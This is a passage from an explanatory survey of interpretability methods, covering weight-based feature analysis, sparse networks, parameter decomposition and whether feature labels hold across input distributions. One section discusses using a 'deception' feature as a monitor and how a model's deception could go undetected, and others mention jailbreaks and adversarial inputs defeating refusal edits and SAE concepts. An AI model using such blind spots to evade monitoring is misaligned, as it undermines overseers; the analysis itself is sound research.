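Y now ranks above X, although its virtual weight is less than a quarter as large. Ameisen and colleagues tried TWERA on a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of the features with the largest virtual weights to it had no obvious relation to games. When they sorted by TWERA instead, many more of the top connections made sense, and the connection from an ultimate frisbee feature, which is relevant to games, stayed near the top.

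TWERA is a poor measure of inhibition. If a source silences the target every time the source fires, the two are never active together, so TWERA is zero and the most reliable inhibition is missing from the results. In the curve detectors, TWERA would miss much of the inhibition they receive from early detectors of the opposite orientation. Turner and colleagues avoid the problem for weights between tokens and features by calculating what the target's activation would have been without the connection.

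Golimblevskaia and colleagues argue that TWERA is unreliable as a weight-based method because it depends on the dataset. It often differs greatly from the virtual weights, and Ameisen and colleagues themselves found that many extremely small virtual weights had strong TWERA values. In the example above, if X were active on nine of the ten tokens in another collection of text, its TWERA would be 2.7 × 0.9 = 2.43, about five times that of Y, even though the model's weights were the same.

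The objection is correct, but it applies to any attempt to remove interference, because whether a weight helps the model depends on the text. The weight from "IN" to "utions" harms the model only because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. In text where it often did, the same weight could help. Golimblevskaia and colleagues instead keep only unusually large weights and check the resulting tokens. This needs much less data but still discards some connections that appear to be real.

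TWERA still keeps some of the information in the weights. Feature activations are never negative, so the data can enlarge, shrink or remove a connection but cannot turn an excitatory connection into an inhibitory one. A later section describes a steering test of whether TWERA predicts a feature's effects better than activation records do.

### Networks with few connections

Another approach is to train a network with less interference. A virtual weight is a sum of products, one for each dimension of the residual stream. If feature A writes only to dimensions 3 and 7 and feature B reads only from dimensions 12 and 40, every product is zero and so is the virtual weight. This almost never happens in an ordinary network, where most features write to and read from nearly every dimension.

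In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most weights to stay at zero during training. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could without losing the ability to do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those they found the same way in ordinary networks with a similar pretraining loss. When they removed only the circuit and kept the rest, performance on the task dropped severely.

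However, sparser weights make a network less capable. Gao's post about the work, also called *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describes training and running sparse networks as extremely expensive, and direct use of the method for the most advanced models as unlikely. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse networks alongside an existing ordinary one, with linear maps called bridges that convert activations between the two. If both networks computed things in the same way, the sparse one could help explain the ordinary one. But a small, interpretable circuit may not accurately reflect what the model does, as was the case for some circuits in a replication by Drori that Turner and colleagues cite.

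The method still needs data to determine what belongs to a circuit, because it keeps only the parts that matter for examples of one task. A weight that doesn't matter for this task may matter for another, and a weight that belongs to several circuits may contribute differently to each.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried to explain single weights across all the training data instead of one task. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes an early version of the procedure. The procedure is to set a weight to zero, measure how much the output probabilities change on many samples, and then examine samples with effects of different sizes and what activates the units at either end of the connection. The goal is a description precise enough to turn into a short program that predicts when the weight matters.

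They later automated the work with a language model. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), they report explaining a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary models such as Pythia-70M. They also count the zeros as trivially interpretable, which raises the overall share of explained weights.

The conference abstract *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* uses the whole training distribution because a component can have different functions on different subsets of inputs. An explanation that passes this test is stronger than one based on a single task. But it still rests on samples from the training distribution, and the weight could matter for another reason on kinds of text that the samples don't contain.

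### Splitting up the parameters

Parameter decomposition splits the weights of an ordinary trained network into simpler pieces that add up to the originals. Braun and colleagues introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition in 2025, and Bushnaq and colleagues followed with Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, which works on larger networks. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) applied a newer version, VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

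Each piece in VPD reads the activations along one direction and writes its result along another. A separate network estimates how necessary each piece is on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (required). Training favours pieces that are rarely necessary, so that a few can account for the model's behaviour on any one input.

To check the estimates, VPD removes supposedly unnecessary pieces in different combinations and measures how much the output changes. Some combinations are random, and others come from a search for the removals that change the output most. Removing all the pieces at once would be too weak a test. For example, the line-break feature has two position inputs that cancel, so removing both would change little. Removing only one could make the feature fire at the wrong time, so VPD has to count both as necessary.

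The pieces can explain attention as well as MLP blocks, and Braun and colleagues used them to edit how their model predicts emoticons. But they do not eliminate interference. Turner and colleagues point out that connections between pieces in different layers still pass through the residual stream, where unrelated directions overlap.

Olah and colleagues also doubt that a network's weights are always a sum of separate parts. Suppose a network must double two features that are never active together, and it stores one as positive values and the other as negative values in the same dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both. If each feature had its own piece with a weight of 2, the pieces would add up to 4, not 2. One could treat the shared weight in this example as a single piece. But features often share weights only partly, and then there may be no natural way to divide the weights.

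Data also affects which pieces the method finds. Suppose that a layer turns the input (x, y) into (2x, 3y). There are at least two ways to split it into a pair of simple pieces:

| Split | First piece | Second piece |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2x, 0) | (0, 3y) |
| B | (x + y, 1.5x + 1.5y) | (x − y, 1.5y − 1.5x) |

If one of the two numbers is always zero in the data, split A needs only one piece for each input, while split B needs both. If x always equals either y or −y, the reverse is true. A method that minimizes the number of necessary pieces would select A for the first dataset and B for the second, even though the layer's weights are the same and both splits are exact for every possible input.

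## Whether activation evidence requires a constant role across distributions

The best way to split that layer depended on the data, although its weights stayed the same. Feature labels raise a similar problem. A researcher who has recorded a feature's activations on one distribution usually wants to make claims about other inputs too. Whether this requires the feature to play the same role on every distribution depends on the claim.

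### Four claims

Suppose that a feature fires on inputs with some property P. A researcher could make any of these claims about it:

| Claim | What it requires beyond the recorded activations |
|---|---|
| On this dataset, the feature fires on P | Nothing |
| The feature detects P | The same trigger on all the inputs the claim covers |
| The feature's function is R | The same trigger and the same effect on all those inputs |
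| Whenever the feature is silent, P is absent | Complete coverage of the ways in which P can occur |

The claim about the dataset summarises the records. If the researcher correctly measured the activations and identified which inputs have P, nothing that happens on another distribution can make the claim false.

Statistics can extend this claim to new inputs from the same source. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the labelling of neurons as machine learning in reverse. Training searches for a network that matches human labels, while labelling searches for a concept that matches a neuron. The usual theory of when a result on a sample holds for the whole population therefore applies. Suppose a researcher compares C concepts with a neuron on n images and scores each concept by its accuracy, the fraction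 of images on which the concept and the neuron agree. With probability at least 1 − δ, every score is within this distance of its true value:

√(ln(2C/δ) / 2n)

With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(10.6 / 20,000), or about 0.023. But the guarantee requires the images to be independent draws from one distribution, and it applies only to that distribution.

The claim that a feature "detects P" goes further than the claim that it fires on P in a particular dataset. Yan and colleagues give the example of a neuron in a chest X-ray model that someone has labelled "lung opacity", but that responds to markings a particular hospital puts on its images. If the markings and the opacity always occur together in the sample, the neuron does fire on the sample's images with lung opacity, but it doesn't detect lung opacity, and images from a second hospital could show this.

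Testing a label's stability may not reveal the error. Yan and colleagues test stability by drawing 100 new samples from the same set of images, labelling the neuron on each sample, and keeping the most frequent labels until they account for at least 95 of the 100 results. In the X-ray example, the neuron could be labelled "lung opacity" all 100 times, because the markings would accompany the opacity in every sample.

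A better test changes the distribution deliberately. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for studying how networks train, recommends testing an explanation on inputs that preserve the proposed mechanism but break the alternatives to it. For the X-ray neuron, these would be images that show either the opacity or the markings, but not both.

The trigger doesn't have to stay the same on every distribution, only on the inputs that the claim covers. If doctors will use the model only at the first hospital, and the markings there always accompany opacity, the wrong label may predict the neuron's activations well. The wrong label becomes a practical problem when the hospital changes its markings or another hospital adopts the model.

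A claim about a feature's function also covers its effect, which activation records do not show. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of evidence: what occurs together, what changes after an intervention, and what would have happened on a particular input if something had been different. Successfully predicting a feature's activations on new text from a description provides only the first kind.

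Evidence from an intervention also comes from a particular distribution of inputs. Suppose that changing some activations makes a model refuse more requests in a set of test prompts. According to Joshi and colleagues, this shows that the change affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that it would work against a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported. A common pattern was generalising from a single distribution. The figure depends on how the annotators understood verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". Joshi and colleagues attribute the problem more to the field's unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

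*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) grades claims about features on six levels. The lowest requires only that the activations contain some information about the feature. The fifth requires that intervening on the feature changes the network's behaviour through the claimed pathway, which a researcher could show with a single set of prompts. The sixth tests whether a role carries over to new cases by requiring the explanation to predict results it was not fitted to.

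### When silence means absence

Researchers rely on the claim about silence when they use a feature as a monitor. If a "deception" feature stays at zero during a conversation, they may want to conclude that the model was not being deceptive. Even a feature that detects most deception might not support this conclusion, because the conversation could contain a kind of deception that the feature misses.

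Shi and colleagues give an example in which a unit's silence is ambiguous. A network stores two features, f₁ and f₂, in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if not. One unit reads f₁ as ReLU(h), and another reads f₂ as ReLU(−h). This works if only one feature is present. If both are present, h is 0 and both units are silent, as they are when neither feature is present. No other way of reading h could distinguish these two cases, because h is 0 in both.

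How often this happens depends on the distribution. If each feature occurs independently on 1% of inputs, f₂ is present on 1% of the inputs that contain f₁, so the first unit misses f₁ on 1% of them. In a dataset where f₂ is present on half of the inputs that contain f₁, the unit misses f₁ half the time, although none of the weights have changed.

Rare properties are especially hard to check. If a property occurs in one image in 1,000, a set of 10,000 images contains only about ten examples. Suppose the neuron fires on all ten. For a single concept, Yan and colleagues' formula for recall (the fraction of inputs with the property on which the neuron fires) gives a margin of √(ln 40 / 20), or about 0.43, so the researcher can be 95% confident only that the neuron fires on at least 57% of such images from the same distribution. More examples would narrow the margin, but no sample can establish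 by itself that the neuron fires whenever the property is present, because that claim allows no exceptions.

Features in language models also fail in this way. For example, a "maths" feature can stay inactive on algebra texts because an "algebra" feature has absorbed them. This inactivity doesn't rule out that the model represents maths through another feature.

### What the weights fix

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines an input-based explanation as a human-readable approximation of the function that maps an input to a unit's activation. That function is fixed once training ends, so the same text produces the same activation whether it came from a novel or a website. In this sense, a feature's trigger does not change across distributions.

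How well a short description fits a neuron can change with the inputs. A straight line can match a small part of a curve almost perfectly and be far off everywhere else. Similarly, "lung opacity" is an approximation that fits the neuron on images from one hospital but might not on images from another.

The same distinction applies to a feature's effects. Hoang and colleagues point out that an SAE feature's decoder vector determines the immediate change from removing the feature, but not how that change spreads through later attention heads and MLPs. Because other signals reaching a later feature can cancel a connection's effect, a description such as "activates the later feature" may be true for only some of the model's inputs.

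A feature's role is constant if the same short description of its trigger and effect stays accurate when the inputs change. We can't determine this from the weights without information about the inputs, and recorded activations can't establish it for other inputs.

### A unit with two inputs

A small example shows what each kind of evidence can miss. A unit has two inputs, a and b, which are 1 when some property is present and 0 when it is absent:

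z = ReLU(1.0a + 0.9b − 0.5)

| a | b | Sum before the ReLU | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Suppose b never occurs in the researcher's dataset, so the records contain only the first two rows. In these records, the unit fires on every input with a and on no others. The description "detects a" would get a perfect score, both on these records and on new examples from the same source.

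On a second dataset that contains b, the unit fires on b almost as strongly as on a. The activation records from the first dataset don't show this. A researcher could infer it from the weights without any examples of b, because b's weight of 0.9 is larger than the 0.5 needed to make the unit fire.

If a and b always occur together, the records contain only the first and last rows, which are equally consistent with a detector of a, a detector of b, a unit that needs both, and a unit that needs either. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about the sentiment and topic of a text, arguing that nobody can find out whether they vary independently without seeing one change while the other stays the same. For this unit, the weights resolve the ambiguity because they show that either input is enough to make it fire.

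Adding b to this example makes "detects a" wrong, but the claim about silence remains true. The unit still fires whenever a is present, because b can only increase the sum. The claim about silence would fail if a could be present at lower values. For example, when a = 0.4 and b = 0, the sum is −0.1, so the unit doesn't fire.

### An input that cancels another

Now suppose that the unit has a third input, d, with a weight of −1.0:

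z = ReLU(1.0a + 0.9b − 1.0d − 0.5)

In the researcher's dataset, d is present whenever b is present and absent whenever b is absent. Only four combinations occur:

| a | b | d | Sum before the ReLU | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The unit again fires on a and on nothing else. On this dataset b never triggers the unit, although its large positive weight suggests that it would. It only offsets most of the inhibition from d. The −1.0 weight from d shows that d could cancel b, but the weights do not show that the two always occur together, which is a fact about the data. The two position inputs to the line-break feature cancelled each other in the same way.

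The weights do show what would happen if d occurred without b. An input with a = 1, b = 0 and d = 1 gives a sum of −0.5, so the unit is silent although a is present. The claim "whenever the unit is silent, a is absent" is therefore false in general, but it holds throughout the researcher's dataset, and nothing in the records indicates that it fails elsewhere.

A researcher can calculate a feature's response to all eight combinations of three on-off inputs, but this soon becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, and a feature in a language model can be connected to many thousands of earlier features. Researchers therefore need activation data to find out which combinations occur, even if they know every weight.

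### How labels bring the data back in

The small unit's weights seem to support conclusions about a and b that do not depend on any dataset, but interpreting those conclusions requires knowing what a and b represent. In a real network, a and b are usually other features, whose labels come from their activations.

Suppose a is an earlier feature, which a researcher has labelled "Polish surnames" after reading its strongest examples in news articles. The feature also fires on drug names, which rarely appear in those articles. The researcher concludes from the weight of 1.0 that the unit responds to Polish surnames, but on medical text the unit also fires on drug names. The weight was correct, but the label for a was accurate only for news. Inferring what a feature does from its connections therefore requires the same assumption as inferring it from activations, applied to the feature's neighbours.

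The effect can be larger when a conclusion depends on several neighbours. If five labels each independently have a 90% chance of holding on a new distribution, the chance that all five hold is only 59%. Researchers can catch some wrong labels by checking whether the connections make sense together, as they did for the curve detectors. But that check won't catch a label that is right on the studied distribution and incomplete elsewhere, because the connections would make sense on the studied distribution.

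The same problem affects conclusions about a feature's effect. "This feature promotes refusal" may mean only that it connects to a later feature that was active when the model refused requests in a particular dataset.

One way to avoid borrowed labels is to trace the connections all the way to tokens. A token's identity does not depend on a dataset, since "green" has the same vector in any text. Golimblevskaia and colleagues start from tokens, as do Liu and Deng, who describe their method as requiring no activation data. These calculations depend much less on data than a label from top-activating examples does, but they still depend on it somewhat.

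Many features have no clear connection to tokens. Most of the features WeightLens could not describe respond to context. That context reaches them through attention heads, and where those heads attend depends on the input.

Even a clear connection to a token doesn't show what the token means in a given text. The "pone" feature from the first section fires on an abbreviation for a scientific journal. In a cookbook, the same token could be part of "corn pone", a kind of bread. The weight between the token and the feature is the same in both texts, so it isn't enough to determine whether the feature is about journals or bread. A researcher would have to know how the feature responds to the surrounding words.

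Normalisation also complicates calculating which tokens a feature promotes. Liu and Deng apply the model's final normalisation to the feature's decoder vector alone, whereas the model normalises the whole residual stream. They acknowledge this choice and compare normalised and unnormalised scores to check how much it matters.

The features themselves may also depend on a dataset. An SAE's encoder and decoder vectors are weights, but training fits them to the network's activations on a particular collection of text. Critics of SAEs report that the features SAEs find depend heavily on that collection. A method that analyzes only the trained vectors needs no further data, but its units are already fitted to a distribution. Transcoders have the same problem, and they may also imitate the original MLP block less accurately on text unlike their training data. The network's own neurons do not have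 this problem, although many are polysemantic.

### The same weights in a different setting

Some critics object that knowing a network's weights is not enough to tell whether it is safe, because the same weights can be safe on one distribution and unsafe on another. Someone who understands exactly how a classifier separates A from B still can't tell whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are. A 2% error rate matters far more if the network sorts edible mushrooms from poisonous ones than if it sorts ripe apples from unripe ones.

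The objection also applies when the task stays the same. Suppose the small unit controls a car's emergency brake. Input a means there is a pedestrian ahead, d means there is glare from the sun, and b is always absent. On overcast days, the sum for a pedestrian is 0.5 and the car brakes. In glare, the sum is 1.0 − 1.0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and the car does not brake. Whether the same weights are safe therefore depends on the climate where the car is driven.

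This is a good argument against judging safety from weights alone, but a weaker one against using weights to infer a feature's role. The weight of −1.0 shows that glare can stop the unit from responding to a pedestrian, which is an important part of its role. To judge how dangerous that is, engineers also need to look outside the network to learn how often drivers meet pedestrians in glare and what happens when the car fails to brake.

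Activation evidence has an advantage here if it is recorded on the roads where the car will drive, because it then shows how often the failure occurs, even if nobody understands the weights. But recordings made only on overcast days would miss the failure. The researcher would then be assuming that the unit responds to pedestrians the same way in all weather, which the weights show is false.

### Describing a role by its conditions

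A researcher can include a role's changes with the input in the description, rather than treat them as a problem for it. For example, the unit with three inputs fires if either a or b is present when d is absent, but only if both are when d is present. Someone who studied the unit first without d and then with it might conclude that its role had changed from "or" to "and". But the two-part description is exact for every combination of inputs, so the researcher doesn't need the role to be constant.

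The green feature that did not affect the answer about grass seems to matter only for some prompts. When researchers at Anthropic asked "What is the hex value of green?", suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00, the code for green, to 0000FF, the code for blue. They tried this question because many of the later features that the green feature connects to concern colour codes. The feature seems to help the model express green as a code but is not needed when the model names the colour. This interpretation rests on only two prompts in a set of preliminary notes, so the feature's role may well depend on other conditions too.

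A more abstract description can sometimes replace a list of conditions. In one task that Hoang and colleagues use, a phrase of random words appears twice, and the model has to repeat the word that followed it the first time. If a feature supports this copying, the description "promotes the word that followed this phrase earlier" fits every prompt, even though the promoted word changes.

A conditional description can also explain why a feature's average effect differs between datasets. Suppose that suppressing the green feature changes every answer about colour codes and no answers about colour names. If 10% of the questions in one dataset are about codes, suppressing the feature changes 10% of the answers. On a web-design forum where 60% are about codes, it changes 60%. The average effect is six times as large, but the feature does the same thing in response to each kind of question. In general:

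average effect = sum over conditions of (share of inputs in the condition × effect in that condition)

A researcher who knows the effect in each condition can use this formula to predict the average on a new dataset by changing only the shares. Joshi and colleagues recommend the theory of transportability, a part of causal inference used to determine when a result from one population carries over to another. They pose as an open research question whether it could predict which prompts an edit should work on before anyone edits the model.

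The reply shows that a feature's role need not be constant across distributions, but the prediction depends on two other assumptions. The first is that the effect within each condition stays the same on the new dataset, which still assumes constancy, though over a narrower range of inputs. The second is that the list includes every condition that matters in that dataset. If the forum contains questions about a third way of writing colours, the formula has no effect to multiply by their share.

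Existing methods for finding the conditions under which a feature fires can miss rare ones. CircuitLens sorts examples into groups that come close to a list of these conditions. In Gemma-2-2B, features averaged 2.8 groups in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. To reduce noise, the method ignores any earlier feature or attention head that contributes to too small a share of the sampled examples. This step could easily remove a pathway that makes the feature fire only in unusual circumstances, and the method can't find the pathway at all if the sample contains no example of it.

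The list of conditions can also become too long. A researcher could describe any feature perfectly by writing one condition for every input, but this would only repeat the records and wouldn't predict anything new. A conditional description is useful if it has far fewer conditions than there are examples and correctly predicts the feature's behavior on inputs the researcher didn't use to write it.

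An incomplete list can still support a claim about what a feature detects or does if the researcher says which conditions the claim covers. For example, "on questions about colour codes, this feature helps produce green" can be true whatever the feature does elsewhere. But a researcher who wants to rule out P altogether cannot limit the claim that P is absent whenever the feature is inactive. One condition missing from the list, such as a pedestrian in glare, is enough to make that claim false.

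## Experiments on whether features keep their roles across inputs

A missing condition is a problem in practice only if features often behave differently on inputs that researchers have not studied. Several experiments have looked for such differences, first in what activates a feature and later in what the feature affects.

### One neuron with several apparent triggers

The best-known warning about triggers, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), concerns neurons, not SAE features. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran BERT, a language model from 2018, on 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions on Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT adds a marker token to the start of each sentence, and they used that token's 768 final-layer activations to represent the whole sentence. They picked neurons at random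 and, for each one, looked at the ten sentences from a given source that activated it most.

Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear trigger in each source, but a different one each time. On Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. In the Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described historical events. In the novels, they described characters taking objects out of pockets, coats and briefcases.

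Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set of ten sentences. They knew the source, but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top-activating sentences for neurons but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences, so they were not imagining patterns everywhere. But they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four sources. Top-activating sentences for random directions in activation space had patterns about as often (82%) as those for neurons, so a pattern in the top examples is weak evidence that the network uses a direction as a unit.

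Neuron 221 computed the same function on every source. Suppose that its activation is 0.9 on questions about songs, 0.7 on sentences that open with a date, and 0.6 on sentences about taking something out. Its ten highest activations would then be on questions about songs in a collection of questions, on sentences that open with a date in an encyclopaedia, and on sentences about taking things out of pockets and briefcases in novels. A label based on one source would be correct for that source, and a label that listed all three patterns would be correct for all of them.

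The real activations are consistent with this explanation. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the range of each neuron's ten highest activations in one source with the range in another, and the two ranges overlapped in only 38% of comparisons. In the other 62%, every top example from one source activated the neuron more than every top example from the other. A neuron's top examples in one dataset may therefore activate it weakly compared with its top examples in another.

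Bolukbasi and colleagues partly attribute the illusion to the shape of BERT's activation space. Sentences from each source occupy their own region, and a simple classifier could tell the sources apart. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction, even a random one, tend to share a topic. Annotators also differed in how many patterns they saw, from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction.

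They also tested, without annotators, whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs within any one source, compared with 1.7% expected by chance, but of only 1.9% in all four sources. Some of BERT's directions seem to have a stable meaning, but over 90% of the relationships found in one source were missing from at least one other.

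SAEs are supposed to separate the unrelated triggers that a neuron mixes together, so these figures do not apply directly to SAE features. The evidence on SAE features is more encouraging but still mixed. Their descriptions stayed similar in meaning when van der Ben and colleagues changed the corpus, but in both the sensitivity study and the tests of "reasoning" features, some features did not behave as expected on newly written texts. Hoang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Li and colleagues in which tiny adversarial changes to the input manipulated the concepts that SAEs represented. Unlike BERT's neurons, SAE features may seldom switch between unrelated topics, but a good label can still miss part of what makes them fire.

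### Removing one feature in many contexts

A feature with a stable trigger could still affect the output differently each time it fires. Hoang and colleagues measured this with a method called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA). They used three SAEs with about 65,000 features each, all trained on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. The three were a standard ReLU SAE, a TopK SAE (which keeps only the k largest activations on each token), and a variant called Matryoshka Batch TopK.

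In each context where a feature is active, FEGA runs the rest of the model twice, once with the SAE's reconstruction of the activations and once with the feature removed from that reconstruction. The difference between the two sets of logits is the effect of removing the feature in that context. Both runs include the SAE's reconstruction error, so the comparison isolates the feature.

FEGA then scales each effect to a length of 1, so that only its direction counts, and calculates the average dot product over all pairs of contexts:

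C = average of vᵢ · vₖ over all pairs of different contexts i and k

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "France" and "Japan". If removing a feature changes their logits by (−2, 0) in one context and (−5, 0) in another, both scaled effects are (−1, 0), so C is 1. If the changes are (−2, 0) and (0, −2), the effects are perpendicular and C is 0. A feature must have a C of at least 0.8 to count as having one consistent direction.

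Hoang and colleagues selected features using five tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | Repeat the word that followed a random phrase earlier | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Word Content | Give the label that the prompt assigned to certain words | 25 | 9 | 14 |
| PrOntoQA | Apply a rule about invented categories, such as "every storpist is a stopin" | 78 | 22 | 20 |
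| Token Translation | Translate a word after seeing a few examples | 27 | 14 | 16 |
| RAVEL | Name the country that a city is in | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 |

The last three columns give the number of features selected from each SAE. The features selected for the first three tasks are pointer-like, because the answer comes from the prompt, while those for RAVEL are value-like, because the answer comes from facts learned in training. Translation involves both kinds, because the prompt sets the task but the model must have learned the words in training.

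For the first four tasks, they kept features that were active on at least 90% of the prompts the model answered correctly. Each feature also had to be active on at least 90% of the questions in at least 90% of the prompt families, which are groups of prompts with the same template, examples or rules. For RAVEL, they searched for a small set of features that can transfer the country from one prompt to another. For example, swapping these features should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing what it says about the city's language.

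After they excluded RAVEL features with too few usable contexts, the results for all three SAEs combined were:

| Effects of removing the feature | First four tasks | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 3 (1.3%) | 25 (0.2%) |
| A few shared directions | 3 (1.3%) | 2,032 (19%) |
| Opposite directions or separate clusters | 0 | 26 (0.2%) |
| Spread over many directions | 74 (31%) | 2,589 (24%) |
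| No pattern that FEGA could classify | 159 (67%) | 5,960 (56%) |
| Total | 239 | 10,632 |

The second row shows the main contrast. Value-like features often had effects confined to a few directions, while pointer-like features almost never did. Hardly any features of either kind had effects confined to a single direction. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing even a feature for France might have different effects depending on the wording of the prompt, such as making another country more likely or favouring a different language.

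Hoang and colleagues also chose the two groups differently. They selected pointer-like features for being active on nearly every prompt, and value-like features for what happened when they intervened. Some of the contrast might come from how the features were selected rather than from their roles. FEGA also used at most 64 contexts per feature, and it could not classify the effects of more than half the features in either group.

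A feature can have a low C and still have a consistent effect on the tokens a researcher cares about, because FEGA compares changes across the whole vocabulary. Suppose removing a feature always lowers the logit of "France" by 2 but also moves 1,000 other logits up or down by 0.1 at random. The squared length of the consistent part is 4 and that of the random part is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, so C is about 4 / 14, or 0.29. The feature would fall far short of the threshold even though it promotes "France" in every context.

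### Different outputs from one operation

The effects of pointer-like features also vary because the prompt supplies the content they point to. Suppose a feature helps the model copy by writing a fixed vector into the residual stream, and a later attention head uses this vector to find and copy the word that followed the same phrase earlier. The same vector can then lead the head to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

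If removing this feature lowers the logit of "apple" by 2 in the first prompt and the logit of "car" by 2 in the second, C is 0. But the change in the logit of whichever word the model should copy is −2 in both prompts.

FEGA by itself cannot distinguish such a feature from one with haphazard effects, because both would have a low C. Hoang and colleagues therefore also removed all the selected features for a task at once and measured the model's accuracy on prompts it had answered correctly. Removing the nine TopK features for Word Content cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, compared with 93.6% on average when they removed nine other features with similar activity. Removing the selected features lowered accuracy more than removing the controls for every task and every SAE, although the difference was small for the ReLU SAE on copying (95.7% against 98.3%).

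Some of these features seem to support an operation that several tasks share. In the TopK SAE, four of the five copying features are also among the nine Word Content features, although the two tasks have different formats. None of the features from the first four tasks is in the RAVEL set for the same SAE.

This makes it plausible that the features perform the same operation across inputs, but it does not identify the operation or show that each feature performs it. A feature that fires at the end of any prompt containing examples might pass the same tests. Showing that a particular feature supports copying would require tracing its connection to the heads that do the copying, or checking that removing it consistently lowers the logit of the word to be copied.

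### An attention head with a wider role than its first label

Researchers have carried out this kind of analysis for an attention head in GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, the correct completion of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". The model prefers the correct name to the repeated one in 99.3% of such sentences.

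Wang and colleagues generated the sentences from 15 templates. To measure a head's direct effect, they replaced its contribution to the output with its contribution on a similar sentence that had three unrelated names. For three heads, this reduced the model's preference for the right name. They called these heads name movers because each attends to a name and raises its logit. For two other heads, 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10) and 11.10, the replacement increased the preference, because these heads normally lower the logits of the names they attend to.

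Wang and colleagues called these heads negative name movers. They speculated that the heads might help the model hedge, so that its loss is lower when it makes a mistake.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) later studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, and found that the head responds to more than names. When earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, earlier layers predict "love" again. The head suppresses this prediction, which makes "war" more likely. In the name task, the name movers predict "Mary", which also appeared earlier, so the head suppresses it even though it is correct.

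McDougall and colleagues supported this description with the head's weights, using the simplifying assumption that each position carries information about a single token. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most when attending to it. For 95.7%, a prediction of the token makes the head attend to it more than to any other token. In real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten whose logits it lowered most in 78.2% of cases.

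To estimate how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they compared two ablations. The first replaced the head's direct effect on the output with its average. The second removed everything except copy suppression. It kept the head's response only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most expected to come next, and only the part of the response that lowered those tokens' own logits. They measured the resulting change in the output probabilities with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

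effect explained = 1 − (change when only copy suppression remains) / (change when the head is removed)

Copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect. For example, if removing the head changed the output by 0.100, keeping only copy suppression would change it by about 0.023. In the 1% of cases where removing the head mattered most, copy suppression explained 88.1%.

This is strong evidence for one main role across ordinary web text, but 23% of the effect remains unexplained. McDougall and colleagues also do not explain exactly when copy suppression occurs or how strong it will be. Because the figure is an average, it would hardly change if the head did something else on a rare kind of text.

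The first label was too narrow because the model nearly always predicted names in the templates. On those sentences, "suppresses names" and "suppresses repeated words that the model expects" make the same predictions. Wang and colleagues had also used the weights, and found that the two heads suppressed the name they attended to in 98% of cases. Weights apply to every input, but this calculation covered only names, so it missed the wider role that the same calculation for the whole vocabulary showed.

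The wider description also explains a result that the first label does not. When researchers remove the name movers, other heads partly compensate. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of this compensation to the two negative heads, which have less to suppress when the name movers are no longer predicting "Mary".

### Whether another dictionary contains the same features

An attention head is part of the network, so two research teams can be sure they are studying the same one. An SAE feature comes from a separate training run, and another run may not produce it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order. The SAEs in each pair differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights.

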